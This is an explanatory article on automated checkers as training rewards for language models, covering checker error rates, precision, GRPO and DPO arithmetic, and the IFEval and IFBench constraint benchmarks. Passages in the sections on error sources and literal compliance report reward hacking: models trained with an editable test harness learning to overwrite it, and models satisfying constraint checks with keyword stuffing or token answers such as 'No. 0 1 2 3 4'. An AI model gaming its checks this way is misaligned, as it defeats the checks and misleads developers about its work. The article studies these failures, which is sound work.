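# Automated checkers as training signals for language models: rules, code execution and retrieved evidence

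## What an automated checker is and how it can be wrong

An automated checker is a program that passes or fails a language model's output without a person reading it. A checker might test whether the output is valid JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), whether its final number matches a stored answer, or whether its code passes a set of tests. Some checkers retrieve documents and test whether they support the output's claims. Developers use the verdicts to evaluate and train models. Research papers often call such a program a "verifier".

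A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model continues text well but is unreliable at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a description of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a model of this kind, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped.

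Developers call this further training "post-training", and Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction tuning, the model learns to reproduce good responses to example prompts. In preference tuning, it learns which responses people prefer. In the newest, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model tries many responses and receives a reward for those that a checker passes.

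In preference tuning, a human labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. This mark is called a preference label. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such labels until it can score any response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The label only compares the two responses, so, as Lambert points out, both may be wrong and the chosen one just less wrong. Labellers also tend to favour long answers, familiar formatting and agreement with their own views, and the final model can learn these preferences from the labels.

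Human preference labels are also expensive. Lambert estimates that a single label costs about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and treats a contract of about $500,000 as small. The most useful labels are for outputs from the model being trained or closely related models, so a team needs new labels as the model changes. Another language model can provide a label for less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while a model's labels are consistent but repeat the same biases throughout the data. For tasks where a program can test something directly, a checker removes the need for preference labels.

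### From an output to a verdict

A checker is a function that takes the prompt, the model's response and usually something to compare the response with. It returns pass or fail, which training code can treat as 1 or 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, uses this form, with an answer key or a test suite as the third input. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20. The checker extracts the boxed number from the response and gives a reward of 1 if it matches 77.

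Lambert helped coin the term RLVR. The group first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards, but a programming task can have many correct solutions, and a function can recognise them all without a stored answer. Training methods use the checker's verdict differently. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares the rewards of several responses to one prompt, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response.

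What the designer wants the output to have, such as being correct, true or useful, is the target property. What the program actually tests is a proxy for it. Suppose a user asks for the three highest mountains in the world as a JSON list, sorted from highest to lowest, with each height in metres and a source. The target property here is a usable list of the right mountains, in the right order, with true heights and a source that bears them out. Four checkers could each test part of this:

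- A format check parses the text and tests for the required fields.
- An execution check loads the list and runs a line of code that compares each height with the next.
- A reference check compares the list with a stored one: Everest 8,849, K2 8,611, Kangchenjunga 8,586.
- An evidence check opens the cited page and tests whether it supports each height.

| Response | Format | Execution | Reference | Evidence |
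|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct list, with "Here is your list:" before the JSON | fail | no verdict: the text does not load | depends on how the program finds the list | pass |
| Right mountains, invented heights in descending order, a real page as source | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Everest, K2 and Lhotse (the fourth highest), each with its true height and a page that gives it | pass | pass | fail | pass |
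| The right three, but with the older figure of 8,848 for Everest and a page that gives it | pass | pass | fail | pass |

The last two responses get the same four verdicts, and so the same total, though most readers would fail the first and pass the second. Every statement in the Lhotse list is true, but the list leaves something out, and checking each height does not test for omissions.

These four checks represent the main families of checkers, which compare the output with a rule, a test run, a reference answer or retrieved documents. In many execution checks, the response is a program, and the checker runs it against unit tests (small examples of input and expected output). Lambert describes the scores of such functions as definitive. That is fair for the proxy being checked, since 8,611 is certainly more than 8,586, but the comparison doesn't establish how high K2 is.

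Checkers in the same family can also use quite different proxies. "Has a source" might mean that the source exists or that it supports the claim. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries for tools that test whether a source exists by checking titles, authors, venues and identifiers. It doesn't cover whether the cited work supports the sentence that cites it, since that requires the full text. A claim about a mountain's height could pass an existence check by citing a real atlas that gives no mountain heights.

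### Checkers with a language model inside

A reward model also turns a response into a number, but it bases that number on patterns in past preference labels and doesn't compare the response with anything external. An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's output. A judge that grades general quality does much the same job as a reward model, while one that grades against a reference answer or document can serve as part of a checker. The distinction between these uses is not sharp, and the literature uses "verifier" for both.

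Evidence checks usually contain such a judge, because deciding whether a passage supports a sentence requires understanding both. *LLMpedia* (2026), which tests encyclopedia articles that a language model writes from its own knowledge, follows this common design. The program splits each article into atomic claims, short statements that it can check one at a time. It searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's wording cannot affect the results. A small language model then labels each claim supported, refuted or insufficiently covered.

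An automated checker can return different verdicts on identical input. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ran an evidence check twice on the same 293 claims, with a fixed random seed and with the judge set to pick its most likely words. The judge received identical requests in both runs but returned a different verdict for 20 claims. Pavlíček and colleagues suspected the server's cache but did not isolate the cause. The changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy moved by only one claim on each of the three datasets. Such changes matter more in training than in an average, because each verdict sets the reward for a particular response.

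### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

A false positive occurs when the checker accepts an output that lacks the target property. A false negative occurs when it rejects an output that has the property. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Recall is the share of good outputs that it accepts, so recall and the false-negative rate add up to one. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are good.

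All of these depend on the choice of target property. Gupta and Joshi give the case of a correct final answer that follows from flawed reasoning. Accepting it is right if the designer wants correct answers, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. The labels also depend on what an author counts as a "positive". Kim and colleagues count a flagged citation as one, so their false-positive rate, the share of valid citations wrongly flagged, is a false-negative rate in the terms used here.

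A checker sometimes returns no verdict because it crashes, runs out of time or abstains. Coverage is the share of outputs on which it does return a verdict. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, argues for reporting coverage separately from error rates, since a program that crashed on every wrong answer would otherwise show a false-positive rate of zero. Xin tested four mathematics checkers on reference answers rewritten without changing their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was a false negative. One checker returned a verdict on 87.3% of the rewrites and accepted all of those. Another judged every rewrite and accepted 95.2%. A single error rate would not show that the first needs a better parser and the second a better comparison.

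How missing verdicts are counted can change a result a great deal. Kim and colleagues developed a rule-based citation tool alongside their benchmark, and it reached a decision on 86% of entries. It caught 99.2% of the false citations among those entries, but 82.0% when every undecided entry was counted as valid. In training, developers must likewise either assign some reward to a response without a verdict or leave the response out. If they assign zero, a checker crash on a good response has the same effect as a false negative.

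### Why a fairly accurate checker can accept mostly wrong answers

A checker's precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, depends on how often the model is correct as well as on the checker's error rates. Suppose that 5% of a model's responses are correct, and that a checker accepts 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 responses, the checker accepts 40 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 40 of the 135 accepted responses are correct, a precision of about 30%.

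*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general quantities. Write p for the share of responses that are correct, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. The share of responses that are both correct and accepted is rp, and the share accepted is rp + f(1 − p). Hence:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When p is 5%, precision is about 30%. When p is 50%, the same checker has a precision of 89%. Judging a test by its error rates while ignoring p is the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. Overall accuracy does little to reveal this problem. When p is 5%, the checker classifies about 895 of 1,000 responses correctly, while a program that rejected every response would classify about 950 correctly.

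The formula also shows that when correct responses are rare, lowering the false-positive rate improves precision more than raising recall does. Raising recall from 80% to 100% increases precision only from 30% to 34%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% increases it from 30% to 81%.

A precision of 30% is still six times the model's own accuracy of 5%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls the difference between the two the verifier gain. If a program draws new responses until the checker accepts one, the chance that the accepted response is correct approaches the checker's precision. At 30%, that may be a worthwhile improvement for someone who wants one better answer, but most of the answers in a training set collected this way would be wrong.

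When most outputs are good, most of a checker's rejections can be mistaken, even if it rejects only a small share of the good ones. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, flagged 47.6% of false citations and 5.0% of valid ones. If 2% of citations were false, only about 16% of those it flagged would actually be false.

The value of p also changes during training, since the purpose of training is to raise it. Precision is therefore a poor way to compare checkers across training runs. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) measured the precision of two judges, each on the outputs of the model it had helped to train, and cautions that the gap may reflect differences between the models as well as the judges. The error rates can change too. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only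 17% of those from a stronger one.

### Where errors enter

Gupta and Joshi map four places at which errors get into training.

The reference may be wrong or incomplete. If the stored list gives 8,849 metres for Everest, the checker rejects a response that gives the older figure, however good its source. The survey reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong.

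Next, the program extracts the part of the response to compare, according to its extraction settings. It may mistake "Here is your list:" for part of the answer and fail a perfect list. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

The test or the judge may be faulty or may test too little. The order check on the mountain list is one example, and even formal proof has a version of the problem. Lean, a proof-checking language, checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

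Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it uses rules or a model. On one set of mathematics problems in the survey, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A learned reward model in the survey had the opposite tendency to the LLM judge, accepting only 2.0% of wrong responses and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

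Finally, if the model can edit the stored list or the test file, it can change the checker instead of the answer. This is one form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the checker's faults instead of by improving the target property. In one experiment in the survey, eight models were trained with a test harness they could overwrite, and two learned to exploit it.

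## How a verdict becomes a training signal

Suppose a model answers one prompt eight times and a checker passes two of the answers. A developer can fine-tune the model on the two accepted answers, train it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers, or use reinforcement learning with each verdict as a reward. These methods use different parts of the information in the eight verdicts, so a wrong verdict harms training differently in each.

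### Filtering: training on accepted responses

In filtering, also called rejection sampling, the model generates several responses to each prompt and the checker tests them. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the responses that pass, just as they would on examples written by a person.

Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, used this method on block-stacking puzzles, with a separately written program, VAL, to check the plans. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, had up to eight attempts at each of 32 puzzles in its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. VAL accepted a plan for 24 of the puzzles, and Salas used those 24 plans to train the same model to answer without thinking. Without thinking, the model solved 1 of 80 new puzzles before training and 57 after. The untrained model solved 30 of the 80 with thinking. Repeating the training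 with eight other random seeds gave scores between 45 and 70.

It is less clear how much VAL's choice of plans contributed. Salas also had the model pick its own training plans from the same attempts, without seeing VAL's verdicts. In one run, the model solved 102 of 160 puzzles after training on VAL's choices and 69 after training on its own. In eight more runs with different seeds, VAL's choices gave clearly better results in two, clearly worse results in one, and no clear difference in the other five. The comparison had little room to show an effect because 13 of the 24 puzzles had only one candidate plan, so the two training sets could differ in at most 11 examples.

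Filtering discards every rejected response, so a false negative only removes a correct example from the training data. A false positive becomes a demonstration for the model to imitate, and nothing in the training data distinguishes it from a correct one, so the checker's precision matters a great deal. A strict filter can also discard a lot of data. For travel planning, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) started with 5,000 cases and kept only responses that completed the task and followed a strict format, which left 1,198.

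### Pairing accepted and rejected responses

A checker can also supply the pairs for DPO. If two of eight responses pass, there are 12 ways to pair a passing response with a failing one. For an accepted response a and a rejected response b, DPO minimises this loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(a) / π₀(a)) − log(π(b) / π₀(b)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the current model gives a response, π₀ is the probability under the model before DPO, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that scales the comparison. The loss falls when the accepted response gains probability relative to the rejected one. This can happen even if both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

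Pairing a passing answer with a failing one uses the failures but discards the pass rate. A pair from a prompt that the model almost always answers correctly looks the same as one from a prompt that it almost always gets wrong. A false positive puts a wrong answer on the preferred side. If the rejected answer is also wrong, the model learns whatever incidental difference separates the two. If the rejected answer is a false negative, the model learns to prefer a wrong answer over a correct one.

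Training on the contrast between better and worse responses can help even when training on the better ones alone does not. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, found that further fine-tuning on responses from Qwen3 32B made its model worse. DPO improved the model when the developers paired such responses with ones from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. The developers assumed that the larger model reasoned better and used no checker to choose the pairs. DPO does not always beat filtering, however. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trained models to judge code, the two methods gave similar results on both model families.

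### Reinforcement learning: the verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model samples responses, training adjusts their probabilities according to the rewards, and the updated model samples again. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide a round of GRPO into four steps: sample a group of responses to one prompt, score each, compare each score with the rest of the group, and update the model. The comparison gives each response an advantage:

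A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the response's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of every token in a response if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

If two of eight responses pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each pass gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The table shows how one wrong verdict changes these values.

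| Group of eight, two of them correct | Mean | Standard deviation | Each pass | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict is right | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One wrong response also passes | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One of the correct responses fails | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. With one false positive, the wrong response's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and training reinforces it as strongly as the two correct ones. The effect is worse when all eight responses to a prompt are wrong and the checker accepts one of them. That response gets an advantage of +2.65, and there is no correct response to reinforce alongside it.

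If all eight responses pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so r − mean is zero for each response. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a group contains no information about which response to prefer, but filtering would still train on it if all eight passed.

Groups whose verdicts all agree are common. If each response has an independent chance p of being correct and the checker makes no errors, the chance that all eight verdicts agree is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is below 1% when p is 50%, but 66% when p is 5% or 95%. Larger groups reduce the chance, to 44% with 16 responses and p at 5%. But if the model never produces a correct response, Rad and colleagues' analysis implies that learning cannot start.

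These groups also waste the computing power used to generate their responses. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of what it took to develop Olmo 3, reports that generating responses uses most of the time and energy in RLVR. Before training, Olmo 3's developers discarded prompts that the model passed too often. During training, they dropped groups with identical rewards and sampled others to keep the batch full.

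The model can still change when the rewards are all equal, because many versions of GRPO include a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. According to a Manning textbook chapter, this penalty can become the main training signal when rewards vanish and contribute to a collapse. Olmo 3's developers removed the penalty.

They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. With the division, the only pass in a group of eight gets +2.65, while each pass in an evenly split group gets +1.00. Without it, the values are +0.875 and +0.5. The division gives extra influence to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

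### Binary, partial and step-level rewards

A reward can also give partial credit. For code, *Olmo 3* tried both a reward equal to the share of tests passed and a reward given only when every test passed. For prompts with several constraints, it rewarded only responses that met them all.

Partial credit provides a signal when no response fully succeeds. Suppose that one of eight programs passes nine of ten tests and the others pass three. An all-or-nothing reward would score all eight the same, but partial credit gives the best program +2.65. It would also get +2.65 if the others had passed eight tests, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. In both cases, training reinforces a program that still fails a test.

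Some developers start with partial credit and then tighten the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* used a summed score for two epochs (passes through the training data), a coarser score for two more, and plain success or failure for the last. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about images, combined several measures of similarity to a reference answer into one score and passed responses that scored above a threshold, which rose during training.

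Other tasks have no natural pass mark. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its open models, describes a task in which the model tracks objects through a video. The checker gives a continuous reward based on how accurately and completely the model locates them.

All of these rewards apply to the whole response, so a faulty step in a solution that ends correctly gets the same positive advantage as the sound steps. A process reward model is trained to score each step separately. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried this early in developing its R1 model and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the reasons from the first version of DeepSeek's paper: steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge as correct or incorrect, and a learned judge leads to reward hacking and needs retraining. Gupta and Joshi cite a later experiment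 in which rephrasing a model's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained from a process reward model, so a large part of the gain depended on wording.

### Combining several checks

The simplest way to combine checks is to add up their scores, but easy checks can then outweigh the important one. Suppose the earlier prompt about the sum of the primes below 20, which is 77, gives a reward of 0.4 for the right number, 0.3 for putting the answer in a box and 0.3 for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Two of eight responses give 77 with no box or tags and score 0.4. The other six give a wrong number in perfect format and score 0.6. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so each correct response gets a normalized score of −1.73 and each wrong one gets +0.58. Training then pushes the model away from the right answer, even though correctness has the largest weight.

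This problem can disappear as training continues. Once every response has the box and tags, the format checks add 0.6 to every reward, and subtracting the mean cancels that 0.6. The advantages of correct and wrong responses then return to +1.73 and −0.58. Before that happens, however, correct responses may become so rare that the model no longer samples any.

The harm lasts longer if the checks conflict. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, because the model mixed languages in its reasoning. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

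A check that is meant to be decisive can also have little effect if its weight is small. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions, has an LLM judge score each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria. For some of the data, it adds a rule-based check as an "objective anchor" against reward hacking. Both scores go up to 25, and the combined score weights the judge at 90% and the rule at 10%. Failing the rule therefore lowers the combined score by 2.5 points, which an increase of about 0.6 in the judge's average rating would offset.

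A gate prevents this trade by voiding the reward if a required check fails. When NVIDIA trained a model for video tasks, it gave a reward of zero to any response without exactly one properly closed block of reasoning. It also set the response's advantage to −5, more than eight times the usual −0.58 for a failure in the worked example. Because this value is fixed, the model still learns from a malformed response when every other response in the group also fails.

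NVIDIA favored short reasoning only in correct responses. A correct response keeps its full reward if its reasoning is at most 1,024 tokens long, and loses up to 5% if it is longer. But the effect within a group can be much larger than 5%. If all eight responses are correct, one is short and the others each lose 5%, the standard GRPO formula gives the short one an advantage of +2.65. The length penalty thus produces a full-strength signal for brevity from a group that would otherwise have produced no training signal.

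Developers can also run a second check only when the first rejects a response. This suits rule-based checkers, which often reject correct answers because of their notation or formatting. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that rules had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. Training with those verdicts gave a score of 51.82, compared with 54.46 when the developers corrected the wrong rejections.

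The second check has to be strict because its false positives are rewarded as correct answers. If the LLM judge from the earlier comparison reviews every response that the rule-based mathematics checker rejects, and the two make errors independently, the false-negative rate falls from 10.4% to 1.7%, but the false-positive rate rises from zero to 33.6%. When 5% of responses are correct, precision drops from 100% to about 13%.

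### From filtered solutions to the recipes of 2026

Verdicts were first used to filter a model's outputs for training. A 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a model on its own successful solutions. *Tulu 3*, which introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024, describes RLVR as a simplified form of this and other earlier work on bootstrapping. For *Tulu 3*, the Allen Institute for AI collected about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could test. A correct response earned 10 points and any other earned 0.

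*Tulu 3* used proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead of GRPO. PPO trains an additional model to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average. Reinforcement learning came after DPO, and its gains were modest. The model with 8 billion parameters improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Adding a reward model's scores to the checker's verdicts made the results noisier.

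*DeepSeek-R1*, released in January 2025 and published in *Nature* that September, made the approach popular. DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without instruction tuning. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy, checked by matching the final answer or running code, and to placing the reasoning between the required tags. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

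DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs, and because retraining them took computing power and complicated the process. To train the full R1 model, DeepSeek ran a round of reinforcement learning, filtered the model's responses, fine-tuned on the accepted ones, and then ran a second round. The second round had 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 included rewards from preference models, because longer use risked reward hacking.

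The open recipes of 2026 applied checkers to many more tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026) used checker rewards first and human preferences in a separate final stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) ran a single RLVR stage that included software engineering, search, safety and chat, with 16 responses per prompt. By October, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* used checkers and reward models in the same stage and sent each response to whichever suited its task.

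More of these checkers now contain a language model. When NVIDIA trained a specialist reasoning model for Nemotron 3.5, it ran code against tests but used an LLM judge to verify answers in mathematics and science. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a wider shift towards judges that score responses against rubrics (weighted lists of criteria) in fields without a definite right answer. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that reducing a rubric to a single reward loses the information about which criteria the response failed.

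In Nemotron 3.5 Super, some verdicts also affect the final model indirectly. NVIDIA trains several specialist models, mostly with checker rewards, and uses them as teachers for one general model. The general model writes a response, the teacher for that subject computes the probability it would have assigned to each token, and training moves the general model towards those probabilities. This step gives a separate signal for every token and needs no checker, but the general model could also learn habits that a teacher picked up from a faulty checker.

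## Rules for format and stated constraints

A rule check tests only the text of the response, without a reference answer, test run or outside document. It might parse the response as JSON and compare its fields with a schema (a list of the fields the data must have), look for required tags, count words, search for forbidden words or check which language the text is in. The format reward in DeepSeek-R1 was a check of this kind. Rule checks run quickly and give the same result every time, and a developer can read the code to see why a response failed.

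A response is syntactically valid if a parser can read it. It follows an explicit constraint if it does what the user literally specified, such as staying within 25 words. It meets the user's intent if it also serves the purpose behind the constraint, such as fitting an explanation into a caption.

Suppose a user wants a caption that explains why the sky is blue. It should have at most 25 words, avoid the word "light" and come as a JSON object with one field, "answer". A checker for this could be:

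```
function check(response):
    data = parse_json(response)
    if parsing failed:                    return FAIL
    if fields(data) are not ["answer"]:   return FAIL
    text = lowercase(data["answer"])
    if number_of_words(text) > 25:        return FAIL
    if text contains "light":             return FAIL
    return PASS
```

| Case | Text in the "answer" field | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Air scatters the sun's blue wavelengths more than its red ones, so blue reaches us from the whole sky. | pass |
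| Bad | Air scatters blue light more than red light. | fail |
| Borderline | Air scatters the blue part of sunlight more than the red part. | fail: "sunlight" contains "light" |
| Empty | (nothing) | pass: zero words is within the limit |

The instruction doesn't specify whether "sunlight" is allowed, so whoever writes the checker must decide. Matching only the whole word "light" would accept "sunlight", "lights" and "lighting". The empty caption passes because it is valid JSON and breaks neither constraint. If the checker is meant to identify usable captions, this is a false positive. A minimum length would reject the empty caption but still accept ten words of nonsense.

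### IFEval: instructions that a program can test

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark that most later work on constraint checkers builds on. People disagree about whether a response has "a funny tone", so IFEval uses only instructions that a short program can test. It has 25 types of instruction in nine groups.

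| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word a set number of times |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole response in one language |
| Length | 4 | Stay within a number of words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Put everything in JSON |
| Combination | 2 | Give two responses with a separator |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only capital letters |
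| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues created 541 prompts by attaching one to three of these instructions to each request, using a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then editing the prompts by hand.

IFEval scores responses in two ways. The strict score tests the response as written, which can produce false negatives. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, an exact match fails because of the asterisks that mark bold text. The loose score therefore uses three edits, which are removing those asterisks, dropping the first line and dropping the last line. Every combination of these edits, including none, is tested, and the response passes if any of the eight resulting versions passes. A JSON caption with "Here is your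 caption:" on the line above it would fail the strict test but pass the loose one.

The loose score also creates false positives, since a response that exceeds a word limit can pass once its first line is removed. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one. The 2.4-point gap includes both corrected false negatives and new false positives. As a training reward, the loose score would also let the model add an unwanted opening line without penalty.

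### IFBench: constraints outside the training set

IFEval no longer separates strong models well. The 64 models on LLM Stats' *IFEval* leaderboard average 0.8, and the top model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, scores 0.950. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. To build a new benchmark, IFBench, they wrote 58 new constraints, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attached them to 300 unpublished user requests. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it.

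Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, includes IFBench in its *All evaluations* list. According to Ai2, the institute that developed IFBench, most tests in the company's main index saturate within about six months, but IFBench has not. Scores have risen unevenly, and new frontier models still don't always do well.

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 constraint types for training, separate from the 58 in the test. They combined these and the IFEval types with ordinary requests, put several constraints in each prompt, and trained models with GRPO. The reward was the sum of the checkers' verdicts on the individual constraints. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare general answers. The last row is for training that also used a reward model.

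| Training after DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Checker rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Checker rewards and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | not given |

The rise on IFBench shows that some of the skill transferred to constraints the model had not practised. The gains varied widely by constraint type. Scores rose from 7.0 to 48.1 on word-level constraints but only from 45.3 to 53.1 on counting constraints.

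Variety in the training data helped transfer. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt gave better results than training with fewer, even though IFBench prompts contain at most two. Models trained on a different range of numbers from the test's (for example, limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20) consistently scored lower than models trained on the same range. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked as well as training on the same range, or better. The models had therefore learned some constraints partly in terms of the particular numbers used in training.

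Pyatkin and colleagues used the same checkers to choose pairs for DPO. Starting from the same model and prompts, GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7. On IFBench, GRPO scored 30.6 and DPO 29.3, so nearly all of GRPO's advantage was on familiar constraints.

### Checkers written by a model

Every new type of constraint needs its own function, which limits how much variety a team can write by hand. In AutoIF, a method from Alibaba's Qwen team, a language model writes the functions. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, describe the steps:

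1. People write a small set of instructions, and the model produces variations on them.
2. For each instruction, the model writes several checking functions and several test cases, which are sample responses with the verdict each should get.
3. A program runs every function on every test case. It keeps functions that run and agree with more than half of the test cases, and test cases that agree with more than half of the functions.
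4. The model describes each remaining function as an instruction. A second model compares this description with the original and discards contradictions.
5. The surviving instructions are joined to real user requests. The model writes responses, the functions check them, and the model rates how well each request, instruction and response fit together. Anything below 8 out of 10 is dropped.

Between 26% and 34% of the data passed the quality filters, depending on the model that generated it. Dong and colleagues used the passing responses for fine-tuning and pairs of passing and failing responses for DPO. Training on data generated by Qwen2-72B raised the smaller Qwen2-7B's loose score on IFEval from 43.6% to 46.6%. Removing all the quality filters reduced this 3.0-point gain by 2.2 points. Qwen2-7B reached 59.5% when the data came from GPT-4, which is better at programming.

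Agreement between the functions and test cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model writes both. If the model treats "at most 25 words" as "fewer than 25 words" throughout, the functions and test cases will still agree, and the description in step 4 won't plainly contradict the original. The resulting checker would reject every response of exactly 25 words.

*AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts from responses that already have correct verdicts. A language model proposes small sets of Python checks and then improves them over 20 rounds. In each round, the program picks a promising set and shows the model up to ten of the set's false positives and up to ten of its false negatives. The model diagnoses the faults and writes up to three revised sets. The search favours sets that are accurate, little explored or small. The final sets contained one to six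 functions.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured accuracy with F1, a single score that is high only when precision and recall are both high. On GPT-4.1's answers to IFBench, search with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised F1 from 29.4 to 81.5, while search with GPT-5.4 raised it only from 28.5 to 42.6. The labels came from IFBench's own checkers, so even the best search only partly reconstructed checkers that already existed.

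The best set of checks also scored 79.5 on answers from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but those answers were to the same 300 prompts. Its code searches for the benchmark's exact phrases, such as "Write each word on a new line", so a user who asked for "one word per line" would not trigger that check. GPT-4.1's IFBench accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% when it could run the checks on a draft before answering. This result has the same limit, because the search had already used labelled answers to those prompts. For other tasks, the checks can also depend on a language model to extract fields from the response, so their input may vary even though the Python code is deterministic.

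### Literal and intended compliance

A more accurate constraint checker doesn't stop a model from satisfying the constraints without doing the task. In the table of training results, checker rewards raised both constraint scores but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3. In Pyatkin and colleagues' example of this failure, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and added constraints on length, keywords and highlighting. The trained model kept repeating the required keywords in bold and didn't solve the problem.

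Frontier models can also satisfy a constraint checker without properly answering the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used three LLM judges to rate, from 1 to 10, how well responses to IFBench prompts answered the underlying request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 on one request with no constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which satisfied the checker but scored 2.00. Across the frontier models tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to have lower quality scores.

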